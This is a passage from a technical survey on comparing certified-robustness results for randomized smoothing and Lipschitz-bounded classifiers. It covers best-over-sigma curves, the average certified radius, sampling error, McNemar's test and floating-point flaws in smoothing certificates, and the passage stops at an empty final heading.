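The noise level σ determines which radii a smoothed model handles well, so papers often train several models and report the best result at each radius. The table shows this for the 2019 CIFAR-10 models of Cohen and colleagues. Later smoothed models do better, but the calculation is the same. The last row is a hypothetical Lipschitz-bounded network.

| Model | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
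|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% |
| σ = 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| σ = 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% |
| Best over σ | 83% | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| Lipschitz network (invented) | 72% | 58% | 41% | 30% | 20% |

The best-over-sigma curve is above the Lipschitz network's curve at every radius, but each smoothed model certifies less than the network at some radius. The network certifies more than the σ = 0.25 model at radii 0.75 and 1.0, and more than the σ = 0.50 model at radii 0 and 0.25. The best-over-sigma curve's 83% at radius 0 comes from a model that certifies nothing at radius 0.5, and the model that certifies 22% at radius 1.0 has a clean accuracy of at most 66%. Nobody could deploy a classifier with the best-over-sigma curve, because the user must choose σ before knowing how strongly an attacker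 will perturb an image.

A best-over-sigma curve is appropriate for evaluating a method at a radius fixed in advance. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* for comparing training methods at a fixed sampling budget. They point out that it matches practice in deterministic certified training, where researchers train a separate network for each radius.

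The ImageNet results of *LipNeXt* at 36/255 and at radius 1 come from separate networks, so a line through both points is a best-over-radius curve for a deterministic method. The fair comparison is with the best smoothed model at each radius. Different clean accuracies within a row are often a sign of such a curve. For example, the SortNet results at ℓ∞ radii of 2/255 and 8/255 have clean accuracies of 67.6% and 54.5%. If a table gives only one clean accuracy, or none, the reader has to look for the training radius of each model.

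When Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with the ℓ2 networks of Wong and colleagues, they drew a separate curve for each deterministic network and each smoothed classifier. A single smoothed classifier with a 110-layer base had higher certified accuracy than every deterministic network at every radius, which is a stronger result than if a curve combining several smoothed classifiers had done so.

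The σ in each row should be the noise level used for smoothing, and the report should state the training noise if it differs. Smoothing one base classifier with two values of σ gives two systems, each with its own clean accuracy. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy falls when the training and smoothing noise differ, and seems to fall more when the training noise is smaller.

### A clean accuracy from the wrong model

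Someone who combines the best results of several models can easily pair one model's certified accuracy with another's clean accuracy. For example, a misprint in the ImageNet summary table of Cohen and colleagues attributes the 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 to the σ = 0.50 model and lists that model's clean accuracy of 57%. The 19% belongs to the σ = 1.00 model, whose clean accuracy is 44%.

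| ℓ2 radius | σ in the summary | Certified | Clean in the summary | Correct σ | Correct clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 | 57% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% | 1.00 | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 | 44% |

The more recent tables of Sun and colleagues agree with the correction. For networks trained with Gaussian noise, they list 19.4% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 and 43.6% clean accuracy for σ = 1.00, compared with 0% and 57.2% for σ = 0.50.

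The mistake overstates smoothing's clean accuracy by 13 points. Suppose a deterministic network has a clean accuracy of 50% and certifies 18% at radius 2.0. It is worse than the printed row on both measures, but compared with the corrected row, it has six points more clean accuracy and one point less certified accuracy. Readers can catch such errors by dividing each radius by its σ. Here the result is 4, which is above the ceiling of 3.81.

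### Frontiers and dominance

At a given radius, each model can be plotted as a point by its clean accuracy and certified accuracy. One model dominates another if it is at least as good in both and strictly better in one. The accuracy-robustness frontier consists of the models that no other model dominates. Method A dominates method B at that radius if, for every model from B, some model from A dominates it.

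In the CIFAR-10 table at radius 0.5, the σ = 1.00 model has 47% clean accuracy and certifies 34%. The σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.50 models both dominate it. Neither of those two dominates the other, because the σ = 0.50 model certifies one point more but has 11 points less clean accuracy. The best-over-sigma curve shows only the σ = 0.50 model's 43%, although most users would probably prefer the σ = 0.25 model if they cared only about radius 0.5.

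The trade can be even more lopsided. In the CIFAR-10 results of Sun and colleagues, the network trained with plain Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 has 68.7% clean accuracy and 23.7% certified accuracy at radius 1.0. The one trained at σ = 1.0 has 51.5% and 23.8%. The usual rule selects the σ = 1.0 model, which loses 17 points of clean accuracy to gain 0.1 points of certified accuracy.

A model with higher certified accuracy than another at one radius may have lower certified accuracy at a different radius. One model dominates another over the whole range only if its certified accuracy is at least as high at every radius, including radius 0. If the two curves cross, the better model depends on the radius and on how much the user values clean accuracy.

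### Text classifiers as a case

Certified accuracy for text measures perturbations by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents LipsLev, a deterministic certifier that bounds how much each edit can change a network's scores. If the margin between two classes is M and one edit can reduce it by at most G, the prediction is stable for M/G edits, rounded down to a whole number. For example, a margin of 2.6 with G = 1 gives a certified distance of 2.

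Each data set has three trained versions of the network, which differ in the norm p that measures distances between vectors inside the network. The table shows averages over three training runs on IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative.

| LipsLev version | Clean | Verified at distance 1 | Verified at distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = ∞ | 74.57% | 31.37% | 5.90% |
| p = 1 | 69.57% | 28.73% | 6.80% |
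| p = 2 | 60.60% | 8.67% | 0.87% |

The paper's text gives 6.80% as the IMDB result at distance 2, for a network with lower clean accuracy than the one with the best result at distance 1. Taking the best value in each column would produce a deterministic best-over-model curve of 74.57%, 31.37% and 6.80%, which no single network achieves. The two leading versions differ at distance 2 by less than the spread between training runs, so the choice between them should depend on the other columns. On AG-News, a set of news items sorted by topic, the p = 2 version beats the other two in all three columns, at 74.80%, 38.80% and 13.93%.

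RS-Del (Huang et al., 2023) certifies the same kind of perturbation by smoothing with random character deletions instead of Gaussian noise. Abad Rocamora et al. classify it as probabilistic and note that it needs more than one run of the network, whereas LipsLev needs only one. Both methods certify insertions and deletions in Levenshtein distance, so their certified accuracies need no conversion between norms.

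A smoothed classifier, which votes over damaged copies of a text, can be less accurate than a classifier that reads the intact text, but its vote can also be stable under more edits than a Lipschitz bound can prove for a small network. Suppose a smoothed classifier labels 70% of AG-News items correctly and certifies 45% at distance 1. Compared with LipsLev's 74.80% and 38.80%, it loses about five points of clean accuracy and gains about six points of certified accuracy, so neither is better on both. A table that reported only one of these accuracies would make one method look clearly better.

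The same paper shows how certified accuracy alone can mislead. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on the Lipschitz constant on SST-2, a set of sentences labelled positive or negative. With the strongest penalty and p = ∞, verified accuracy was 55.7% and clean accuracy 56.2%. The LipsLev network with its constant fixed at 1 had 7.3% verified accuracy and 62.8% clean accuracy. But always predicting the most common class is right on 55.7% of these sentences, so the penalised network had learned almost nothing. No edit can change the output of a constant classifier, so its certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy at every distance. Both certified and clean accuracy should therefore be compared with the share of the most common class.

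### Systems that combine two networks

Horváth and colleagues built a system, ACES, that can move along the frontier without retraining. It consists of a smoothed network, an ordinary accurate network without certificates, and a selector that chooses which of the two labels each image. The selector computes the entropy of the smoothed network's class probabilities on each noisy copy of the image, which measures how spread out they are. If the entropy is below a threshold θ on most copies, the smoothed network labels the image. Otherwise, the ordinary network does.

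An attacker could try to change the selector's decision instead of the label, so ACES certifies both. It smooths the selector too, and gives each certificate half of the permitted error α. An image's certified radius is the smaller of the two certificates' radii. An image that goes to the ordinary network gets a radius of 0. If the sampling cannot determine the selector's decision, ACES returns a label with radius 0 if both networks agree, and otherwise abstains.

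The table shows ImageNet results with σ = 0.5, where the ordinary network is the EfficientNet-B7 mentioned above.

| θ | Clean (PREDICT) | Sent to the smoothed network | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 83.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 45.0% | 33.6% | 28.2% |
| 0.2 | 75.4% | 63.8% | 43.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 78.0% | 48.4% | 39.2% |
| 1.0 | 57.2% | 100.0% | 51.6% | 42.2% |

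Lowering θ from 1.0 to 0.3 reduces certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by 3 points and raises clean accuracy by 11.6 points. At larger radii, ACES can beat ordinary smoothed models on both clean and certified accuracy. The most accurate single smoothed model that Horváth and colleagues trained with the same method had 63.6% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy at radius 2.0. An ACES system built on a smoothed network with σ = 1.0 reached 66.8% and 22.6%.

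ACES uses an ordinary network for some images, so that network's noise-free accuracy legitimately counts towards clean accuracy. The system cannot certify those images at any positive radius, however, so its curve drops abruptly just after radius 0. With θ = 0.1, its clean accuracy is 80.0%, but at any positive radius it can certify at most the 45.0% of images that go to the smoothed network. The upper limit for its certified accuracy at 36/255, bracketed from the entries at 0 and 0.25, is therefore 45.0% instead of 80.0%.

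Müller and colleagues proposed the construction in 2021 for deterministic certifiers, and ACES applies it to probabilistic ones based on smoothing. If only the smoothed side of a comparison adds an ordinary network, its clean accuracy rises for a reason unrelated to the certifier. A fair comparison adds such a network to both sides or to neither.

### The average certified radius

Many papers on smoothing summarize the whole curve with one number, the average certified radius. It is the mean certified radius over all test images, with a radius of 0 for images that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. For the ten invented images in the first section, the radii of the eight correctly labelled ones add up to 5.69, so the average is 0.569, and two images account for more than half of it.

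Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 that propose general smoothing methods. Ten customised the base model and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those based the claim on the average radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

Their first objection is a theorem that a classifier giving every input the same label can exceed any target average certified radius if the sampling budget n is large enough. With K classes, the most common class contains at least 1/K of the test images. Each of those images gets the ceiling radius, so the average is at least 1/K of the ceiling, which grows without limit as n grows. The proof's printed formula for the required n has a fraction upside down, but the argument holds without it.

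The constant classifier's average radius grows slowly with the number of copies. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, it is only 0.38 at σ = 1 with 100,000 copies, compared with 0.534 for a network trained with Gaussian noise. But it also grows in proportion to σ. At σ = 2.25 it would be 0.86, above the highest CIFAR-10 result of Sun and colleagues (0.844), even though the classifier is right on only 10% of images. Papers usually compare models at the same σ, which prevents a model from gaining an advantage this way.

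The ranking of two classifiers can also change with the sampling budget. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a data set with two equally common classes, using σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One always predicts the same class, and the other correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image.

| n | Constant classifier | p_A = 0.9 on every image | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 | Constant |
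| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 | p_A = 0.9 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 | Constant |

The constant classifier stays ahead above 200 copies. With 100,000 copies, its average certified radius is about 1.91, compared with about 1.26 for the other classifier. Yet the other classifier labels all images correctly and certifies all of them up to a radius of 1.26, while the constant classifier certifies half of them up to a radius of 3.81.

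Very easy images cause the distortion. The radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) rises steeply as p_A approaches 1, so a small improvement there can add over a thousand times as much as the same improvement near one half. With σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.76 to an image's radius, as much as raising it from 0 to about 0.78. Raising a hard image's p_A from 0.1 to 0.4 adds nothing, because the certified radius is zero when p_A is below one half.

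Sun and colleagues found signs that training methods had adapted to this. On CIFAR-10, the newer methods left more images with p_A near 0 and more with p_A near 1 than plain training on noisy images did. For each method, they also measured how strongly easy images (p_A above one half) and hard images influenced the updates to the network's weights. Under plain noise training with σ = 0.5, the influence of easy images was 0.45 times that of hard images. Under CAT-RS, the strongest of the earlier methods, it was 4.28 times as large.

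They then tried to raise the average by deliberately neglecting hard images. They trained a network on noisy images for 60 or 70 epochs (passes through the data), then discarded every training image whose p_A was below a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5. They showed the network the remaining images more often if their estimated radius was larger. Finally, they turned the noise added to easy images towards directions that make the network fail, without changing the noise's length. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for σ = 1.0, where 58% of the training images were kept.

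| Training | Average radius | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Same, hard images discarded | 0.665 | 46.8% | 37.6% | 28.7% | 12.6% | 7.4% |
| All three changes | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 20.6% | 16.1% |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 19.3% | 14.2% |

The three changes together gave the highest average radius at all three noise levels on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they recovered between 85% and 97% of the improvement that earlier methods had made over plain noise training. In the table, the average radius rises by 58%, but clean accuracy falls by 9.5 points. The curves meet at radius 0.5, where both models have a certified accuracy of 36.5%.

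A gain in average radius can still come with a model that is better by almost any standard. At σ = 0.25, discarding hard images without the other changes removed about 9% of the training set. Certified accuracy rose by 2.6 to 4.4 points at every listed radius above 0, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Sun and colleagues say that the field has made real progress at large radii, but they argue that the average alone is not enough to tell an improvement like this one from one that sacrifices clean accuracy.

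For a fixed budget, they propose the best-over-sigma curve as a replacement. When budgets vary, they recommend publishing the distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated with a large number of copies such as 100,000, so that readers can work out certified accuracy for other budgets. In their example, certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1.0 with only 100 copies and α = 0.01 requires a p_A of about 0.81. In their model, 31.6% of images reach that value, so certified accuracy should be about 31.6%. This is approximate because an image near the threshold may pass or fail depending on the noise.

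One model is better than another at every radius and budget if, at the same σ, it has a larger share of images above each level of p_A from 0.5 to 1. Often neither model meets this condition. At all three values of σ, plain noise training was best for p_A between 0.5 and about 0.65, and other methods were best near 1.

A deterministic certifier has no p_A, so this distribution cannot be used to compare the two families. The average radius can be computed for both if the deterministic method returns a radius for each image, as Lipschitz-bounded networks do. The norm, pixel scale and resolution must also match for the averages to be comparable.

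Even then, the average is a poor basis for comparison. A smoothed classifier can't certify a radius above a ceiling that depends on n, but a Lipschitz-bounded network has no ceiling. Adding 1,000 to the score of one class leaves the network's Lipschitz constant unchanged. On CIFAR-10, a network with constant 1 would then certify a radius of about 700 for the tenth of the images in that class, and its average radius would be about 70. Real networks are far from this extreme, but a few images with very large margins can raise a deterministic average more than the ceiling allows for a smoothed classifier.

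Published tables rarely give enough data to calculate the average radius. For the larger CIFAR-10 network in *LipNeXt*, the certified accuracies at the three listed radii imply an average radius of at least about 0.25, but they give no upper bound because the table stops at 108/255. An experimenter who has the per-image radii and needs a single number can cap every radius at a common value below the smallest ceiling before averaging. In the ten-image example, a cap of 0.95 lowers the average from 0.569 to 0.469 and reduces the two largest radii's share of the total from 51% to 41%. The capped average treats both families alike, but it doesn't show the radius at which two curves cross.

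## From certified images to a test-set figure

A certified accuracy of 49% on 500 images means that the certifier passed 245 of them. If the certifier is probabilistic, as it is for a smoothed classifier, some of those 245 certificates may be false. Both kinds of certifier also have sampling error, because a different 500 images could give a different count. Sampling error is usually several times larger than the error from false certificates.

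### A lower bound that allows for false certificates

Theorem 6 of Cohen and colleagues converts approximate certified accuracy into a lower bound on the true certified accuracy. Let m be the number of test images, Y the number that CERTIFY labels correctly and certifies at radius r, and ρ the permitted probability that the bound itself fails. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the true certified accuracy is at least

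[ Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α)·ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m) ] / (1 − α).

The proof splits the test images into good ones, on which the smoothed classifier is correct and stable at r, and bad ones. Only bad images can produce false certificates, and each does so with probability at most α, so the average number of false certificates is at most α times the number of bad images. Subtracting α accounts for this average. The two terms with ln(1/ρ) account for the chance that the actual number is higher. They come from Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent events is likely to exceed its average. Dividing by 1 − α raises the bound slightly, because the correction is needed only for bad images.

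For Y/m = 0.49, α = ρ = 0.001 and 500 images, the numerator is 0.4900 − 0.0010 − 0.0053 − 0.0046 = 0.4791. Dividing by 0.999 gives a lower bound of 47.96%, about one point below the reported 49%. With 10,000 images, the subtracted terms total only 0.24 points and dividing by 0.999 adds back 0.05, so the bound is 48.81%.

The theorem assumes that the noise for each image is independent. If an experimenter reused the same noise for every image, false certificates could occur together and the bound might fail. The bound holds at only one radius at a time. Dividing ρ by seven gives a bound that holds at seven radii at once, but lowers the 500-image result to 47.8%.

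Cohen and colleagues plotted both quantities for an ImageNet model with σ = 0.25, using 500 images and α = ρ = 0.001. The two curves almost overlap. Cohen and colleagues call the difference negligible, so they omit the correction from their other experiments.

False certificates are much rarer than the theorem allows. With σ = 0.25 and n = 100,000, an image needs about 97,870 matching copies to be certified at radius 0.5. An image with p_A = 0.975 has an exact radius of 0.49, and 97,870 is more than seven standard deviations above its expected count. Only images with an exact radius just below 0.5 have a meaningful chance of a false certificate.

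The theorem is also conservative at small m. With 500 images and α = 0.001, the probability of five or more false certificates is below 0.0002, so a direct calculation guarantees at least 241 true certificates, or 48.2%. At α = 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is small enough for the union bound to cover all 500 certificates, Theorem 6 still subtracts about half a percentage point.

Using a proved lower bound can still change a ranking. Suppose a smoothed classifier certifies 49.0% of 500 images and a Lipschitz network certifies 48.4%. After the correction, the theorem guarantees the smoothed classifier only 48.0%, and the direct calculation guarantees 48.2%, so its lead is no longer proved. Omitting the correction favours smoothing by up to one percentage point on 500 images and by about 0.2 percentage points on 10,000.

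### The test images as a sample

If a certifier would pass a share p of all images of the same kind, the share it passes in a random sample of m images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m). About 95% of such samples give a share within 1.96 standard errors of p. The table compares this margin with the correction from Theorem 6 for a measured share of 49%.

| Test images | Correction for false certificates (α = ρ = 0.001) | Sampling error, 95% |
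|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.04 points | ±4.4 points |
| 1,000 | 0.65 points | ±3.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.19 points | ±1.0 points |
| 50,000 | 0.11 points | ±0.4 points |

A one-point gap between two methods is therefore too small to interpret on 500 images, with or without the correction. On 10,000 images, such a gap begins to be interpretable, and the correction is only a fifth of the gap. Cohen and colleagues' judgement is sound in practice for this reason, though a bound that lowers certified accuracy by a whole point is not negligible by itself.

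A deterministic certifier has the same sampling error from the choice of test images. A Lipschitz network that certifies 245 of 500 images has 245 true certificates, but its certified accuracy on new images is still uncertain by about 4.4 points either way. If the claim concerns only the images in a benchmark, a deterministic result on the full set has no sampling error. If the claim is about which method would do better on new images, even the full CIFAR-10 test set leaves an error of about one point on each figure.

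### Subsets and full sets

Smoothing papers often certify only a subset of the test images because certification is slow. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image, so the 50,000 images of the validation set would have taken about two months on one graphics card. They certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 500 from ImageNet. Horváth and colleagues and Delattre and colleagues later also certified 500 ImageNet images. *LipNeXt* criticises smoothing for this, saying that the computation it requires has limited most evaluations to at most 1,000 images.

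The choice of subset matters as well as its size. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images for each of its 1,000 classes. If the software sorts them by class, the first 500 images cover only ten classes, while taking every hundredth image covers 500. Taking the first thousand images of a test set is reasonable only if the classes are in mixed order.

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) avoids the problem in its main evaluation by certifying all 2,021 images of CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set made to resemble CIFAR-10. For a slower attack test, it selects images by ranking their hashes, which are scrambled numbers computed from the data. It fixed this protocol before running the model, so nobody could pick images on which the method did well.

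Testing on a subset does not in itself favour either family, but choosing between models on that subset favours the family they belong to. Suppose ten smoothed models are equally good and any two of them disagree on 10% of images. The best of the ten on a given 500 images will, on average, score about 1.5 points above its true certified accuracy. An experimenter who selects a model on one subset should report its result on other images.

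When one method reports results on a subset of the test set and the other on the full set, the subset may contain easier images. Suppose a smoothed classifier certifies 49.0% of 500 ImageNet images and a Lipschitz network certifies 46.0% of all 50,000, but the network's per-image file shows that it certifies 48.2% of the same 500. The gap on shared images is 0.8 points instead of 3.0, and adding it to the network's 46.0% gives 46.8% as the best estimate of the smoothed classifier's result on the full set.

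A table in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* compares smoothing, run on only 100 street scenes from the Cityscapes data set, with a Lipschitz network run on the whole test set. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, smoothing certified 83.13% of pixels and the Lipschitz network certified 81.80%. The table reports a standard deviation of 0.33 points over five smoothing runs.

The binomial formula does not apply here, because pixels in one image are not independent. If the certified share of pixels had a standard deviation of 10 points across images, the average over 100 images would have a standard error of one point, and a gap of 1.3 points could easily come from the choice of images. If the five runs used the same 100 images, the standard deviation across runs includes none of this error.

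### Comparing two certifiers on the same images

Two certifiers tested on the same images tend to pass the same easy ones and fail the same hard ones. Treating their results as independent samples ignores this overlap and overstates the uncertainty of the gap in certified accuracy. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes McNemar's test, which uses only the images on which the two disagree, as the standard test for two classifiers on paired data. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) reports an earlier finding that McNemar's test is preferable to a test on the difference of two proportions.

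For certified accuracy, an image counts as correct in the test if it is correctly labelled and certified at radius r. The following table shows an invented result for 500 images at radius 0.5.

| | Lipschitz network certifies | Lipschitz network does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing certifies | 207 | 38 | 245 |
| Smoothing does not | 18 | 237 | 255 |
| Total | 225 | 275 | 500 |

Smoothing certifies 49% of the images and the Lipschitz network 45%. They disagree on 56 images, of which smoothing certifies 38 and the Lipschitz network 18. If neither certifier were better, these should split about evenly. Treating the two results as independent samples ignores this pairing and would give a 95% interval of 4.0 ± 6.2 points for the gap, which includes zero.

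Let b and c be the two counts. *BACH* (2018), the report of a contest on breast cancer images, gives the usual form of the statistic, (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), and a threshold of 3.841 for significance at the 5% level. In the example, the statistic is 19²/56 = 6.4, so the gap is significant. The paired 95% interval is 4.0 ± 2.9 points. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which uses the test to compare text detectors, replaces the statistic with an exact calculation when there are fewer than 25 disagreements. This calculation gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven. For a split of 15 to 5, that probability is 0.041.

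The same table can show how false certificates affect the comparison. In the worst case, four of the smoothed classifier's certificates are false, and the Lipschitz network also certifies all four images. Those images move from the top left cell to the cell below it, so the split becomes 38 to 22 and the statistic falls to 3.75, just under the threshold. This case is very unlikely, but it shows that a four-point gap on 500 images can be barely large enough to be significant.

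Card and colleagues stress that a test may also miss a real difference. The chance of detecting one, or the test's power, depends on the number of test items, the true gap and how often the two systems agree. They estimated that on SST-2, with 1,821 test sentences, a new model would have to beat the best existing one by 1.02 points for an 80% chance of detection. Papers that claimed an improvement on SST-2 reported an average gain of 0.57 points. They also warn that when a low-power test finds a significant gap, the observed gap tends to exaggerate the true one.

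Smoothing and Lipschitz networks probably disagree more often than two similar language models do. If they disagree on 10% of images, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 4.0 points on 500 images, 2.8 on 1,000 and 0.9 on 10,000. Finding no significant difference on 500 images is therefore weak evidence that the methods are equal. The experimenter should also choose the test radius in advance, because reporting the most favourable of many radii tested makes a chance result more likely.

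### Noise seeds and training runs

Rerunning CERTIFY with fresh noise changes the outcome only for images whose certified radius is close to the test radius. For the 2019 CIFAR-10 model with σ = 0.25, certified accuracy near radius 0.5 falls by about 0.7 points for every 0.01 of radius. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, the noise shifts each radius by about 0.002. Repeated runs should therefore differ by about 0.03 points on 10,000 images and 0.13 points on 500, much less than the sampling error.

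Experimenters can remove even this variation when they compare ways of computing a radius from the same model. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* applies three calculations to the same batches of noisy copies of each image. At radius 0.7, two of them certify 6.43% and 6.63% of the 2,021 images, a difference of four images. Because the noise is shared, the whole difference comes from the calculations. Sharing noise does not help in comparisons with a deterministic certifier, which uses no noise.

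Training is a separate source of variation. With both probabilistic and deterministic certifiers, two networks trained with the same method but different random starting weights will certify somewhat different images. McNemar's test compares two particular networks, so it cannot show that one training method is better than another. Park and colleagues average their baselines over three random seeds, but all the baselines use the same trained base classifier as their own method. The averages therefore describe how the certifiers perform on that classifier, not how much retraining it would change the results.

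Suppose three training runs of method A certify 49.5%, 48.2% and 49.3% of the test set, and three runs of method B certify 47.9%, 48.8% and 48.0%. The averages are 49.0% and 48.2%, a gap of about 0.8 points with a standard error of about 0.5, so these runs cannot establish that A is better. Reporting only the best run of A and a single run of B could give a gap of 1.6 points.

*LipNeXt* reports single figures without error bars, and some neighbouring results in its tables are very close. Among the networks trained with synthetic images, three earlier designs certify 78.1%, 78.2% and 78.3% of CIFAR-10 at 36/255, so each differs from the next by about ten of the 10,000 test images.

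The same paper proves that its activation function, with one setting, can express the older MinMax activation if a rotation is added on each side. The two should therefore be equally expressive, yet the networks trained with them differ by 0.2 to 0.3 points at every listed radius on CIFAR-10. This difference may be due to chance or to how training proceeds. Either way, a gap of that size between two designs is weak evidence that one can represent more robust classifiers.

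### What a table should state

A reader can judge a gap between two certified accuracies if the table or its caption gives the following:

1. The number of test images, how the experimenter chose them, and whether both methods used the same ones.
2. The count of certified images as well as the percentage, for example "245 of 500 (49.0%)".
3. For smoothing, whether the figure is approximate certified accuracy or the lower bound from Theorem 6, with α and ρ.
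4. The 95% sampling interval, here 44.6% to 53.4%, and the meaning of any other "±" in the table, which may describe images, noise seeds or training runs.
5. For two methods on shared images, the two counts of disagreement at each radius, from which anyone can compute McNemar's test.
6. The number of training runs, and whether the figure is their mean, median or best result.

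## Checking that each certificate is valid

Probabilistic and deterministic guarantees both hold only if the implementation meets the assumptions of its theorem. An invalid certificate gives too large a radius, so a table of unchecked results favours the certifier with the less careful implementation. Some of the faults below affect far more images than an α of 0.001 allows for.

### Rounding errors in Gaussian smoothing

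The smoothing theorem relies on the noisy copies of an image overlapping heavily with the noisy copies of its neighbours. Single-precision floating-point numbers keep about seven significant decimal digits, so a computer rounds the sum when it adds noise to a pixel value. The rounding leaves traces of the original value. Voráček and Hein (2023), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built classifiers that detect these traces.

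The smallest example takes a single number as input. The base classifier subtracts a = 210/255 from the input, adds a back, and returns class 1 if the result equals the input. In exact arithmetic it would always return class 1. In floating point, noisy copies of a pass the test because each one is already a rounded sum of a and some noise. Noisy copies of 0 pass only 46% of the time, because the subtraction rounds off the last digits of many of them.

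With σ = 0.5, the base classifier assigned class 1 to all 100,000 noisy copies of the input a. A simple confidence bound gave a certified radius of 1.26, and the Clopper–Pearson bound gives 1.9. Both certificates are invalid, because the point 0 is only 0.82 from a and the smoothed classifier returns class 0 there.

The same trick works on whole images if the classifier applies the test to every pixel value. For each CIFAR-10 test image, Voráček and Hein raised 512 randomly chosen pixel values by one level, an ℓ2 distance of less than 0.09. The share of noisy copies that passed fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, although CERTIFY would have given the original image a radius of 3.81 at σ = 1. They also built a two-class classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Changing a single pixel value, with a perturbation of length below 1, fools it on all of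 them.

These classifiers memorise the test images, and a dishonest vendor could attach one to an ordinary network so that it takes effect only near images from a leaked test set. The underlying problem is more general. Voráček and Hein estimate that for many CIFAR-10 images there is another image, differing by at most two levels in every pixel value, such that a noisy copy of the first has a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ of also being a possible noisy copy of the second. Among 100,000 copies, the probability of one or more shared copies is therefore at most about 2%. Without assumptions about the base classifier, the counts at one image then give almost no information about the other.

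Their repair uses the fact that pixels have only 256 levels:

1. Put a rounding step in front of the base classifier, so that it receives only whole pixel levels, from a range wide enough to hold nearly all of the noise. The theorem covers any base classifier, including this one.
2. Calculate in high-precision arithmetic the probability that the noise moves a pixel by each whole number of levels.
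3. Draw the moves directly from uniformly random 64-bit integers, and add them to the image in whole levels, where no rounding occurs.

The probability that any pixel in 100,000 noisy ImageNet copies deviates from the ideal distribution is below 0.000004. In the one-number example, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of 0.6, which does not reach the point at 0.82.

The repair changes little for ordinary networks. On 500 CIFAR-10 images with 100,000 copies each, certified accuracy with and without it differed by at most 0.4 percentage points, or two images, and neither was consistently higher. With the repair, certification took 9.87 seconds per image instead of 9.82 when all images shared one set of noise, and 31.70 seconds when each image had its own.

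Sharing noise keeps each certificate valid, but Theorem 6 of Cohen and colleagues no longer applies. An experimenter can use the union bound instead, because it doesn't require independence.

CERTIFY also assumes that the base classifier handles each noisy copy independently of the others. Voráček and Hein give the example of a program that violates this assumption by returning one class for its first million calls and another afterwards. A more ordinary violation is a network left in training mode, where some normalisation layers make each output depend on the other images in the batch.

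### Noise levels chosen separately for each image

Súkeník et al. (2021) showed that methods that choose σ separately for each test image to give it the largest radius lacked a valid proof. A small σ suits small radii and a large σ suits large ones, so the resulting curve would lie on or above the best-over-sigma curve and appear to belong to a single system.

The theorem assumes that the classifier uses the same σ at x and at every neighbour of x. If the rule picks a slightly different σ for a neighbour, the two noise distributions may hardly overlap, because in high dimensions nearly all Gaussian noise has almost the same length for a given σ. On CIFAR-10, the noise has a length of about 27.7 at σ = 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.35, and a length of about 29.1 at σ = 0.525.

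Suppose the base classifier returns class A for inputs within 28.4 of x and class B for all others. At x, with σ = 0.5, about 97% of the noisy copies get class A, and the formula gives a radius of about 0.96. If the rule sets σ 5% higher, at 0.525, for an image very close to x, only about 3% of that image's noisy copies get class A. The smoothed classifier then returns B for that image, even though it is well inside the certified radius.

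The simplest solution is to choose a single σ before seeing any image. Another is to prove that the rule makes the same choice everywhere within the claimed radius, as ACES does for its selector. Súkeník and co-authors also found a valid certificate for noise levels that vary very slowly, but the variation allowed shrinks as the number of pixels grows. Researchers who list one result for several values of σ in a table should state whether they chose σ per model or per image.

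### Radii predicted by a trained network

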